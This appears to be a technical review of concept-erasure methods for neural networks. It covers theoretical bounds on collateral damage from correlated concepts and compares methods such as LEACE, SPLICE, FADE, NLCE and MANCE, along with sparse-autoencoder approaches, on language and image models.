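Even if a network gave every concept its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, removing one concept could still damage another if the two tend to occur together. A key in a picture is some evidence of a lock, so a representation that contains information about keys also contains some about locks. To remove all the information about locks, a developer would have to remove some of the information about keys too. Avitan and colleagues name both correlated data and superposition as causes of damage.

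### A ceiling on what can survive

Suppose 50 of 100 pictures show a lock. Keys appear in 40 of those 50 and in 10 of the others, so "lock" and "key" are both present or both absent in 80 pictures. A developer removes "lock" completely from a network's representation of the pictures, and a classifier then uses the edited representation to decide which pictures show a key.

The classifier must label pictures "key" equally often in the two sets, because otherwise its labels would reveal something about locks. If it labels 25 pictures "key" in each set, it misses at least 15 of the 40 keys that appear with locks. In the other set only 10 pictures show a key, so at least 15 of the 25 labels are wrong, for a total of at least 30 mistakes. Using the label 40 times in each set allows a perfect score on the pictures with locks but causes at least 30 mistakes on the rest. No other rate does better,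 so the classifier is right at most 70 percent of the time, even if the original network recognized every key.

The ceiling falls as the concepts agree more often. It is 95 percent when they agree in 55 percent of cases, and 50 percent, the same as chance, when they always agree.

In general, let *p*₁ be the share of inputs with concept B among those with the target A, and *p*₀ the share among those without A. Let *q* be how often the classifier answers "B", which must be the same in both groups. Within each group, the error rate is at least the difference between the true share and *q*. Therefore

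error₁ + error₀ ≥ |*p*₁ − *q*| + |*q* − *p*₀| ≥ |*p*₁ − *p*₀|

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this inequality for fairness research, where A might be gender and B high income. The shares *p*₁ and *p*₀ are called base rates. The proof depends only on the classifier's answers, so the bound holds for any network and any removal method. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that the error rate in at least one group must be half the difference in base rates or more.

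Incomplete removal loosens the bound. If the rates at which the classifier answers "B" can differ by *g* between the groups, the error rates must sum to at least |*p*₁ − *p*₀| − *g*. In the lock example, allowing a difference of 20 percentage points raises the maximum accuracy from 70 to 80 percent.

For "cat" and "lynx", the bound requires very little damage. Suppose no picture shows both animals, and 1 percent of the pictures without cats show a lynx. A classifier could find every lynx without revealing whether a picture shows a cat, as long as it also labeled 1 percent of the cat pictures "lynx". The bound therefore can't explain the large losses on lynxes in EraseBench.

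Zhao and Gordon also tested the trade-off on US census data from 1994, in which 31.0 percent of men and 11.3 percent of women had high incomes. They trained a network to predict income while penalizing it if a second network could infer gender from its representation. With the strongest penalty, the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes fell from 18.9 to 2.8 percentage points, and the network's overall error rate rose from 15.7 to 20.1 percent.

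However, a weaker penalty had reduced the difference to 3.2 points with an error rate of only 16.6 percent. At the strongest penalty, the two groups' error rates summed to 36 percent, while the bound required a sum of at least 17 percent. There was a trade-off, but the difference in base rates does not by itself explain the size of the loss.

### Why perpendicular directions are not enough

Suppose a network represents each picture as two numbers, (*a*, *b*). The first is 1 if there is a lock and −1 if there isn't, and the second is defined the same way for keys. The two directions are perpendicular, so deleting *a* leaves *b* intact. But guessing from *b* whether there is a lock still gives the right answer in 80 percent of pictures.

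The average representation is (1, 0.6) for pictures with locks and (−1, −0.6) for those without. The line between these averages tilts toward "key" only because of the correlation. Any method that makes the averages equal has to remove this tilted direction.

*LEACE* set out the standard way to do so in 2023. Its formula is

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

where *μ* is the average representation. The matrix *W* rescales the representations so that they vary equally in all directions, *P* picks out the part that correlates with the target, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. Among all edits that multiply a representation by a matrix and add a constant, this one makes the averages equal with the smallest mean squared change. It turns (*a*, *b*) into (0, *b* − 0.6*a*).

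| Picture shows | Share of pictures | Key readout before | Key readout after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock and key | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Lock only | 10% | −1 | −1.6 |
| Key only | 10% | 1 | 1.6 |
| Neither | 40% | −1 | −0.4 |

After the edit, the average readout is zero both with and without a lock. The readouts for the two common kinds of picture are now much closer to zero, so a little noise could make a classifier mistake one for the other. The edit makes the smallest possible change, but it still damages "key" because removing "lock" requires a change partly along the "key" direction.

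Without noise, the sign of the readout still identifies every key. This doesn't violate the 70 percent ceiling, because the edit has not made the representation independent of locks. Readouts of 0.4 and −1.6 occur only when there is a lock, so a nonlinear probe could recover "lock" perfectly. Even the rule "positive means lock" would be right 80 percent of the time. LEACE's guarantee about linear classifiers covers common training losses, such as logistic loss, but not the accuracy of every cutoff.

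The damage can be small in practice. When *LEACE* removed gender from a language model's representations of short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The typical difference between how well it recognized men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier raised its accuracy to 78.1 percent, but also raised the difference to 0.158.

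Methods with the same guarantee can also do different amounts of damage. When the researchers removed part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. SAL is an older method that also makes the averages equal but ignores correlations among the representation's numbers. Removing the same number of random directions had no measurable effect.

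### Protecting a second concept

If a developer knows which concept to protect, the edit can account for it. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds a second condition to LEACE. Its method, SPLICE, makes the average representation the same for every value of the target concept, while leaving the covariance between the representation and the protected concept (how strongly they vary together) exactly as it was. This is possible unless the two concepts correlate with the representation along the same direction.

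In the lock example, SPLICE changes the key readouts to 0.625, −2.5, 2.5 and −0.625. This returns the average readout for pictures with keys to 1, its value before any edit. But these numbers are the LEACE readouts multiplied by 1.56, so SPLICE has recovered none of the information that LEACE removed.

Holstege and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If two methods remove the same directions, a linear classifier retrained on either method's edited representations makes the same predictions, as long as its training does not penalize large weights. SPLICE can help when there is such a penalty, or when the later layers are not retrained after the edit.

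Language models are an example of the second case. Holstege and colleagues tried to remove gender stereotypes (plumbers are men) from three Llama models while keeping facts about gender (waitresses are women). They measured the factor by which each kind of information changed the odds that a model would continue a sentence with "he" instead of "she", where a factor of 1 means no effect.

| Model | Stereotype: original | LEACE | SPLICE | Fact: original | LEACE | SPLICE |
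|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes. SPLICE always left factual gender with more influence than LEACE did, which Holstege and colleagues count as a success. In the two Llama 2 models, however, SPLICE made that influence much stronger than it was originally, while LEACE kept it closer to its original strength. Preserving a covariance therefore does not always preserve a model's behavior. SPLICE also sometimes fails when applied to a model's middle layers.

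### Removing only what the other concept does not imply

A developer could also aim to remove only what the representation reveals about locks beyond what the key implies. Even after a perfect edit, a key would still be evidence of a lock, because the two tend to appear together in the pictures. In the example, setting *a* to zero is enough. The key readout stays the same, and nobody can guess correctly more than 80 percent of the time whether a picture has a lock.

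He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the two aims conflict. If keys are more common in pictures with locks, a linear score that tracks keys should be higher on average for those pictures. LEACE and SPLICE both remove that difference, so the score can track keys only if it also treats pictures with and without locks differently, which reveals extra information about locks. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) makes a related point about fairness: when base rates differ between groups, removing group information both overall and within each outcome class leaves no information for predicting the outcome.

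He and colleagues tested both aims on 19,237 chest X-rays. They tried to remove the concept of a chest tube while preserving that of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), which doctors often treat with such a tube. Pneumothorax appeared in 88 percent of the X-rays with a tube and 11 percent of those without. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random X-ray with pneumothorax higher than a random one without it, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

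LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731. Removing tube information separately within each diagnosis lowered it only to 0.865. As in the lock example, LEACE did the most harm to the common combination, making pneumothorax harder to detect in patients with a tube than in those without one.

The edit that caused the larger loss hid the tubes little better than the other. With either edit, an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect tubes with an AUROC of about 0.77, down from 0.87. LEACE lowered a nonlinear classifier's AUROC for pneumothorax only from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the information remained in a form that linear classifiers could not use.

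These X-rays also show how correlation can make damage asymmetric. By the bound, completely removing "tube" would force the two error rates for pneumothorax to sum to at least 77 percent. Removing "pneumothorax" would force the error rates for tubes to sum to at least 38 percent, because 39 percent of the X-rays with pneumothorax show a tube, compared with 1 percent of the rest. Removing a concept does more damage when the other concept nearly always accompanies it.

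He and colleagues then repeated the LEACE experiment with 85 pairs of facial attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, and four image models. Most of the linear classifiers' loss came from comparing faces that had the target attribute with faces that didn't. In the most strongly correlated third of pairs, this part of the loss averaged 0.031 to 0.039 in AUROC, depending on the model. For nonlinear classifiers, it was at most about 0.003.

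They could also predict this loss before editing anything. Their formula uses the base rates and how well a classifier recognizes the second attribute among faces with the target and among faces without it. It explained 92 to 96 percent of the variation in loss across pairs, while the strength of the correlation alone explained 41 to 53 percent. For the X-rays, it predicted a loss of 0.146, and the actual loss was 0.128. This is strong evidence that correlation causes damage when a linear classifier reads an edited representation. They did not test whether the formula works for image generators or for unlearning by fine-tuning.

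### How much complete removal could keep

LEACE leaves nonlinear traces of the target. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that a method that left no traces could preserve at most *H*(*X* | *A*), the information in a representation *X* that remains unknown once the target *A* is known.

An edit can keep as much information as possible and still destroy the related concept. In the lock example, a representation contains 1.72 bits of information, of which 0.72 bits remain once the lock is known. An edit can keep all 0.72 bits by recording only whether lock and key agree. They agree in 80 percent of pictures whether or not there is a lock, so this record carries no information about locks. It carries none about keys either, since exactly half the pictures in which they agree show a key. A different edit, which assigns some outputs at random, can keep the same 0.72 bits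 and let a classifier reach the 70 percent ceiling on recognizing keys.

The limit holds when the number of possible representations is finite and larger than the number of target values, each representation occurs with only one target value, and the edit uses only the representation, not a label for the target. The paper's method reaches the limit when the representations in each group have the same set of probabilities, as they do for pictures with and without locks. It then matches representations with equal probabilities and gives the matched representations the same output. When the probabilities differ, the method assigns some outputs at random. It still removes the target completely but loses more of the other information.

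On artificial data, the method removed the target and reached the limit when the probabilities matched. LEACE kept a lot of information but leaked the target, while two earlier nonlinear methods hid the target but lost much of the other information. The researchers also removed gender from word vectors and religion from GPT-4 representations of online comments. Their method leaked less than the others and kept about as much other information as the earlier nonlinear methods. For these two tasks, they had to estimate the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee was only approximate.

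A stronger claim is that complete removal leaves nothing useful. *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that faithfully removing harmful concepts is infeasible in general nonlinear settings. Its theorem assumes that the representation has finite variance, that the concept has a fixed set of possible values, and that the two are statistically dependent. According to the theorem, any edit that makes the representation independent of the concept but still lets the representation vary does more damage, measured by mean squared change, than replacing every representation with the overall average.

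This is false as stated. We can replace the key in the earlier example with something unrelated to locks, such as whether the picture is in color, where *c* is 1 for color and −1 for black and white. Deleting *a* from (*a*, *c*) leaves (0, *c*), which is independent of locks but still varies. The mean squared change is 1, while replacing every representation with the average, (0, 0), gives 2. The proof wrongly assumes that anything independent of the target must be constant once the target is known, but some pictures of locks are in color and others are in black and white.

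A more cautious version of this view may still be true. *LEACE* conjectures that nobody can feasibly hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a network could in effect encrypt the concept, and finding all of it would be as hard as breaking the encryption.

Yang and colleagues propose a remedy with a different goal. They train a language model to name any unsafe concepts in a request before it decides whether to refuse. This can stop harmful answers, but the concepts remain readable because the model still has to recognize them.

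### Which data and which goal

The bound applies to a particular dataset, not to the concepts in general. If the developer counts four times each of the 20 pictures that show a lock or a key but not both, the correlation disappears and the ceiling rises to 100 percent. Zhao and Gordon suggest reweighting data like this during training. But on the original pictures, a representation that reveals keys would still reveal something about locks. The developer has to decide which data the removal should work for, such as the training data or the inputs that users are likely to provide.

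The bound also applies only when the goal is to make a concept undecodable. An image generator that never draws locks could still draw every key correctly, and its internal activity could still represent both. The methods in EraseBench were meant to stop a generator from producing the target concept, so the bound doesn't explain why using them to remove "lock" damaged "key".

Correlation could still contribute to that damage through the examples a method learns from. If a developer locates "lock" by comparing pictures with and without locks, and keys are more common in the first set, the difference will include keys. Choosing sets in which keys are equally common would remove keys from the average difference, even though locks and keys would still appear together elsewhere.

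## The view that imprecise methods cause the damage

Many engineers who design removal methods think much collateral damage is avoidable because current methods change more of the network than the target requires. For example, if removing "lock" damages "key" because the examples of locks contained too many keys, better examples would prevent the damage.

The best evidence for this view is that methods differ greatly in how much they damage the same network. RECE and STEREO suppressed their targets about equally well, but RECE kept three times as much of the neighbors' score. In language models, the ripple curve for ELM looked much the same across four model families. *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* compared methods on concepts of varying similarity to the target, measured by image embeddings. Accuracy broke down at about 78 percent similarity with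 ESD and 80 percent with Receler, but only beyond 90 percent with SPM, which adds small selective modules to the generator. If overlap inside the network alone determined the damage, the choice of method should matter much less.

Researchers have traced the excess damage to poorly chosen replacements for the target concept, edits that push activations outside their normal range, removal of structure that the target shares with other concepts, and training that does not protect related concepts.

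### Choosing a replacement

Most of these experiments use diffusion models, which start from random noise and repeatedly predict and subtract the noise in the image. To redirect a target, developers train the model to respond to the target's name with the noise prediction it originally made for the replacement's name. Bui and colleagues reasoned that a replacement close to the target would require smaller changes to the weights and so do less harm to other concepts.

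They tested this on NetFive by trying seven replacements for the target in each group: a synonym, two close relatives, a broader category such as "dog", two unrelated concepts and an empty prompt. The synonym did the least damage but was the worst at removing the target. The unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. In all five groups, a close relative, such as "Clumber spaniel" for the English springer or "moving van" for the garbage truck, preserved the other concepts best. However, the model drew bell cotes and oboes worse no matter which replacement they used.

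The experiment on Welsh springer spaniels seems to contradict this result, because the closer replacement, "English Springer", preserved adjacent breeds less well than "dog" did (61.4 against 66.7 percent). But *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* reports that the combined score for removal and retention rose from 64.75 to 69.40, which implies that removal rose from 63 to about 80 percent. The lower retention may simply result from more thorough removal, and the experiment covers only one breed.

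Bui and colleagues automated the choice in a method called Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE). Let *e*(*c*) be the original model's noise prediction for concept *c*, *e*′(*c*) the edited model's prediction, *t* the target and *r* a possible replacement. AGE solves

min over the edited weights, max over *r*, of ‖*e*′(*t*) − *e*(*r*)‖² + *λ*‖*e*′(*r*) − *e*(*r*)‖²

The maximization chooses the replacement. The first term is large when *r* differs from what the edited model produces for the target, which rules out synonyms. The second is large when the edit has changed the model's output for *r*, which favors close relatives of the target because they suffer most of the damage. Without the second term, the search would favor concepts very unlike the target. The minimization then adjusts the weights to make the same sum small, so the first term moves the model's output for the target toward *r* and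 the second repairs the damage to *r*. *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. AGE can also blend several concepts into one replacement.

In the experiment that removed five of ten unlike categories at a time, AGE scored 95.6 percent on the other five, compared with 79.9 for the next-best method and 56.1 for ESD. AGE also removed the targets more thoroughly than ESD (95.7 against 88.9 percent), so most of the damage from ESD was avoidable. But categories such as churches, parachutes and golf balls are not closely related, so the result is little evidence about damage to concepts close to the target. AGE's advantage was smaller for artists' styles, where it preserved other styles slightly better than a competing method but removed the target style less fully.

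### Replacing a concept with its sibling

In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed replacing a target concept with a sibling, a concept in the same broader category that lacks the target's defining attributes. They kept the removal method fixed and varied the replacement for ten targets, including cats, knives and the Eiffel Tower. The table gives the average percentage drop in the model's response to the target and to its neighbors. The last column divides the neighbors' drop by the target's.

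| Replacement | Examples for "cat" | Drop for target | Drop for neighbors | Damage per point of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps with target | Kitten, house cat | 4.2 | 1.4 | 0.33 |
| Looks similar | Tiger, lynx | 10.1 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| General or empty | Animal, empty prompt | 12.9 | 2.6 | 0.20 |
| Sibling | Raccoon, wolf, rabbit | 15.5 | 2.3 | 0.15 |
| Unrelated | Chair, airplane | 25.3 | 4.5 | 0.18 |

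Unrelated replacements did the most damage, but they also removed the target concept most thoroughly. Relative to how much of the target they removed, sibling replacements did the least damage, though not by much. Much of the apparent advantage of close replacements may therefore come from removing less of the target.

In the full SELECT procedure, a language model first lists siblings of the target concept. SELECT discards those that a second language model associates with the same words as the target, then picks as the replacement the one that fits most naturally into prompts written for the target. It adds other siblings to a list of concepts to protect. For "cat", SELECT chose "dog" as the replacement and protected raccoons, lions, tigers, bears and wolves.

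Zhang and colleagues tested SELECT on nine targets with SPEED, a method that calculates new weights without further training. The target still appeared in 45.9 percent of images on average when the replacement was an empty prompt, compared with 0.5 percent with SELECT. Accuracy on neighbors rose only from 91.4 to 92.5 percent, so the gain was almost entirely in removal. The comparison changed the protected concepts as well as the replacement. For "cat", the versions with fixed replacements protected concepts such as pianos and toasters.

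An experiment on celebrities varied the replacement while protecting the same 100 people in every version. With MACE, using sibling concepts instead of the general replacement "a person" reduced recognition of the removed celebrities from 2.5 to 1.6 percent, but it also reduced recognition of the protected ones from 79.0 to 76.9 percent. With SPEED, recognition fell from 24.2 to 12.7 percent for the removed celebrities and from 89.3 to 88.7 percent for the protected ones. In these tests, sibling replacements made removal more thorough but did not better preserve the protected celebrities.

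The replacement may matter more for some targets than for others. Zhang and colleagues copied one attention layer at a time from an edited model into the original and measured how much of the removal effect each layer reproduced. A single layer accounted for 72 percent of the effect on average for celebrities, compared with 26 percent for objects. Concepts whose effects were spread over more layers tended to resist removal with more of the replacements, although the correlations within each category were modest (0.32 to 0.42).

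### Keeping activations within their normal range

A network's representations of ordinary inputs do not fill the whole space evenly. Avitan and colleagues assume that they lie near a thinner region called a manifold, like a curved sheet of paper in a room. An edit that pushes a representation off the sheet could disturb concepts that have nothing to do with the target. Their method, MANCE, tries to keep each representation on the sheet:

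1. Train a nonlinear probe for the target and find the direction *u* in which a small move of representation *x* would change the probe's output most.
2. Find the unedited representations nearest to *x* and the main directions in which they vary. These directions define the tangent space, a flat approximation of the sheet near *x*.
3. Project *u* onto the tangent space, giving more weight to directions in which the nearby representations vary more.
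4. Subtract a multiple of the part of *x* that lies along the resulting direction. The move cannot exceed a fixed fraction of the average distance from *x* to the nearby representations.
5. Repeat, training a new probe every eight rounds to find any remaining traces of the target.

Suppose the nearby representations lie along a horizontal line and *u* is (0.6, 0.8). Projecting *u* onto the line gives (0.6, 0), so the edit moves *x* along the line instead of off it. If the nearby representations are 2 units away on average and the limit is 10 percent of that distance, *x* can move by at most 0.2 in one round. Ordinary projection uses one direction for every input and has no such limit.

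Avitan and colleagues tested MANCE in 119 settings. Thirty-nine involved removing sycophancy, gender or safety information from 13 language models. The other 80 involved 40 facial attributes, each tested with two sets of control concepts that the edit should preserve. They measured leakage as how much more accurate a new probe was than always guessing the most common answer, and compared methods at the same maximum loss on the control concepts.

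In the language models, adding MANCE after another method greatly improved removal without increasing the measured damage. With at most one percentage point of loss allowed, it reduced average leakage from 19.1 to 1.5 points after LEACE, from 15.2 to 1.8 after INLP, and from 11.5 to 1.6 after IGBP.

To test whether the tangent space was responsible, the researchers compared MANCE++, a version that starts with two simpler edits, with a variant that followed *u* in any direction. With a limit of three points of loss, MANCE++ left no leakage on average, while the variant left 9.8 points. MANCE++ stayed within the limit in 37 of the 39 language settings, compared with 30 for the variant.

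The variant also lacked the limit on how far each representation could move, so this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the tangent space. Both methods used the same average multiplier in step 4, but the distance moved also depends on how much of *x* lies along the chosen direction. The variant may therefore have moved some representations much farther, and part of the gain could come from the limit.

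More precise edits reduced the damage, but MANCE++ still had more trouble preserving correlated concepts than uncorrelated ones. Under the stricter of two limits on damage, it worked for 39 of the 40 facial attributes when the controls were those least correlated with the target, but for only 19 when they were the most correlated. For "male", the most correlated controls included wearing lipstick.

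A similar problem affects sparse autoencoders. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) examines SAeUron and a related method, SAEmnesia. To remove an object, these methods multiply its latents by a negative number and then rebuild the activation. A latent with a value of 2 might become −15, although latents are never negative in normal use. The rebuilt activations spread over a wider range than natural ones. When the researchers tried to remove horses, strong edits produced severe visual flaws, while weaker ones left recognizable horses.

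Cassano and colleagues propose using the latents only to find the target. Their method finds the patches of an image where a "horse" latent is unusually active, then replaces the network's vectors for those patches with vectors copied from elsewhere in the same image. Every vector therefore comes from the generator. On a benchmark of 20 objects and 50 styles, the method scored up to 95.33 percent on average, 3.82 points above the best earlier autoencoder method for removing objects.

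This result suggests that an autoencoder can identify a concept well and still be a poor tool for changing it. That may help explain why, in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, SAeUron damaged related concepts while leaving many of the targets visible. But copying patches would not protect a zebra if the "horse" latent also responds to zebras. Even when each vector is natural, the new arrangement may not be. For example, a patch of sky could end up in the middle of a field.

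### Sparing what concepts share

Even an edit that stays within the normal range can remove too much if its direction includes features that the target shares with other concepts. A direction for "cat" might combine features specific to cats with fur and whiskers, which lynxes also have. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) introduces CARE, a method that estimates which parts of the target's direction overlap with a set of retained concepts and reduces those parts before editing the model.

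Suppose the direction for "cat" is (0.8, 0.6), where the first number stands for what only cats have and the second for what they share with the retained animals. If CARE reduced the second number to 0.1, the edit would mostly spare the shared part. But a prompt for a cat would still produce something with fur and whiskers, perhaps recognizable as a cat.

CARE has a setting that controls this trade-off. In tests on objects, styles and celebrities, CARE changed retained concepts less than competing methods did and was competitive at removing the target. When retained concepts look very similar to the target, though, a more aggressive direction can remove the target better, according to the paper. CARE can prevent unnecessary damage, but a developer still has to decide how much of the shared structure to remove.

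### Protecting neighbors during removal

Another approach is to specify which related concepts the method should preserve. FADE, the method introduced in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, finds them automatically. It generates images of many concepts, averages the image embeddings for each concept, and selects the five concepts most similar to the target.

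FADE then trains small additional modules with three penalties. The first pushes the target's prediction closer to its neighbors' predictions than to its own original prediction. The second steers the target toward an empty concept. The third penalizes any change in the predictions for the five neighbors.

*Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* tested FADE on three dog breeds, three flowers and three birds. The table shows one breed, one flower and one bird. The first number in each cell is the percentage of target images that a classifier no longer recognized as the target, and the second is the classifier's accuracy on the target's five neighbors.

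| Method | Welsh springer spaniel | Barbeton daisy | Blue jay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 100 / 20.0 | 100 / 48.0 | 100 / 15.0 |
| UCE | 98.2 / 41.8 | 99.0 / 53.6 | 100 / 32.0 |
| SPM | 57.8 / 65.1 | 70.0 / 91.6 | 85.4 / 80.2 |
| Receler | 100 / 2.4 | 100 / 6.3 | 100 / 0.7 |
| FADE | 99.6 / 92.6 | 99.9 / 92.4 | 100 / 97.3 |

These results are the strongest support for the engineers' view. Receler and FADE both removed the target almost completely from the same generator, but the generator lost almost all of its ability to draw the neighbors with Receler and very little with FADE. The damage from FADE was uneven. After it removed the Welsh springer, accuracy on Brittany spaniels fell from 95.4 to 81.9 percent, while accuracy on Sussex spaniels stayed at 99.7 percent.

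However, people rated FADE lower than the classifier did. When 40 participants judged images for all nine targets, they rated its removal successful only 51.9 percent of the time and its preservation of neighbors successful 69.6 percent of the time. Some participants may have been unable to tell similar breeds apart, but the results still depend a lot on whether people or a classifier judge the images.

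The three penalties also depend on one another. Without the penalty that protects neighbors, accuracy on the Welsh springer's neighbors fell from 92.6 to 80.2 percent, but removal also fell, from 99.6 to 25.4 percent. The test therefore doesn't show how much that penalty alone protects neighbors when removal is equally thorough.

In some failures of the older methods, the model seems to lose the link between a name and its meaning. *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* reports that after ESD or Receler removed "blanket flower", a prompt for a black-eyed Susan flower produced a girl with a black eye, and one for a Sweet William flower produced a man. The models could still interpret the words in these names but no longer treated them as the names of flowers. FADE and SPM did not cause this kind of mistake.

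Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, protect neighbors without any further training. Their method, NLCE, searches a large collection such as Wikipedia titles for concepts with embeddings similar to the target's. It filters out abstract and obscure ones, then ranks the rest by visual similarity. NLCE edits the weights that carry information from the prompt into the image by multiplying them by

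*P* = *I* − *βP*_t + *γP*_n*P*_t

Here *I* leaves a vector unchanged, *P*_t picks out its part along the target's directions, and *P*_n picks out its part along the neighbors' directions. The number *β* controls how much the edit removes, and *γ* controls how much it puts back.

In the simplest case, the target and its only neighbor have one direction each, with a cosine of 0.6 between them, and *β* and *γ* are both 1. Removing the target's direction lowers the neighbor's readout by 36 percent, as with ordinary projection, and the last term restores this loss in full. But the last term also turns the target's vector, which projection would have deleted, into 0.6 times the neighbor's vector. The target's readout is then 0.36 instead of zero, so protecting the neighbor leaves a trace of the target. NLCE therefore has two more stages, which find where traces of the target remain in the image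 and suppress them.

When NLCE removed the bluetick, a breed of hound, none of the test images still showed it, and accuracy on the other breeds was 75.9 percent. RECE also removed the bluetick completely, and accuracy on the other breeds was only slightly lower, at 73.3 percent. For the Chesapeake Bay retriever, accuracy on other breeds was 79.1 percent with NLCE and 61.5 percent with RECE, but 16 percent of NLCE's target images still showed the retriever, compared with none of RECE's.

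The difference was much larger when the researchers removed ten breeds together. NLCE kept 91.9 percent on the remaining breeds, while RECE kept 19.5 percent and UCE 10.2 percent. However, the removed breeds still appeared in 26.8 percent of images with NLCE, compared with 2.0 percent with RECE and 3.6 percent with UCE. NLCE avoided the collapse that removing many concepts usually causes, but partly because it removed less. The results for ten flowers were similar.

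### Neighbors that nobody listed

FADE, NLCE and SELECT protect concepts that a person or a program has identified in advance, and CARE relies on a set of retained concepts. A model represents far more concepts than any list contains, so a method could perform well on the listed concepts and still damage others. MANCE learns the normal range from ordinary inputs, so it does not need such a list to make its edits. But Avitan and colleagues could measure damage only on the control concepts they had chosen, and they acknowledge that their results do not cover everything else in a representation.

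*Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* tested FADE on both protected and unprotected concepts. For each target, FADE protected the five most similar concepts and left those ranked 6th to 100th unprotected. Accuracy stayed above 75 percent for both groups. Among the ten concepts closest to the target, accuracy generally improved with distance from it. FADE's protection therefore seems to extend beyond those five concepts.

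But every unprotected concept in this test was less similar to the target than the protected ones, so it was probably in less danger. The test doesn't show what would happen to a very similar concept missing from the list. Researchers could find out by protecting only the first, third and fifth most similar concepts and testing the second and fourth. If those two survived about as well as the others, FADE would be preserving the concepts similar to the target in general. If they did much worse, it would mainly be repairing the concepts on its list.

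The NLCE experiments offer some evidence, because they tested the other categories in each dataset, whether or not the search had selected them as neighbors. After NLCE removed one dog breed, accuracy on the other breeds was still 21 to 24 points below the original model's.

Longer lists of protected concepts do not fully solve the problem. When Amara and colleagues protected more animals related to cats, cats began to reappear. Lists can also conflict when a developer removes many concepts at once, because a sibling that SELECT would protect for one target may be another target. Zhang and colleagues therefore did not use SELECT's own protected lists in their large experiments on celebrities and artists.

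## Do networks contain separate units that match concepts?

If a network had a separate unit for each concept, developers could find the unit for "cat" and switch it off without affecting "lynx", so they would not need lists of protected neighbors. That unit would have to be active when, and only when, a cat is present, and no other concept could depend on it. The engineers' view is most plausible if such units exist. If similar concepts share units, we should not find separate units for concepts as close as cats and lynxes.

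Single neurons are poor candidates for units that match concepts, because many respond to several unrelated things. But features can have perpendicular directions that don't line up with neurons, as "cat" and "castle" do in the earlier two-unit example. Researchers therefore look for directions instead, mostly with sparse autoencoders.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its latents

Researchers run a network on a large amount of ordinary data, record its representation *x* at one layer, and train the autoencoder to make this sum small:

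‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

Here *x̂* is the autoencoder's reconstruction of *x*, the *f*'s are the non-negative values of its latents, and *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. The training does not specify which concepts the latents should represent.

The second term is supposed to make latents match concepts. In the two-unit example, "cat" was the pattern (1, 1). A dictionary with one latent per unit needs two latents to rebuild this pattern, each with a value of 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary with a latent pointing along (1, 1) needs only that latent, with a value of 1.41. Training therefore favors the concept's direction over the units' directions.

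Researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would list the network's true features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls such features canonical if the list is unique and complete, and none of its features can be divided further.

### Separating gender from profession

Some of the best evidence for usable units comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024). They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using the representations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. All the professors in the training biographies were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender.

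The researchers identified 67 latents that influenced the classifier and read examples of text that activated each one. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women, and switched those off. They call this procedure SHIFT. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
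|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons switched off | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answers matched the person's gender, so the ideal is 50 percent. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. Switching off neurons worked much less well, even though the researchers gave this method an unfair advantage by choosing the neurons using labels from the balanced data.

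The autoencoders' latents separated profession from gender, although the classifier's training data gave it no way to distinguish them. This was presumably because the autoencoders had learned from general text, in which the two do not always go together. The result is good evidence that the network encodes gender and profession at least partly separately. It is weaker evidence for a single "gender" unit, since the signal was spread over dozens of latents. Gender and profession are also much less alike than a cat and a lynx, so the result may not extend to closely related concepts.

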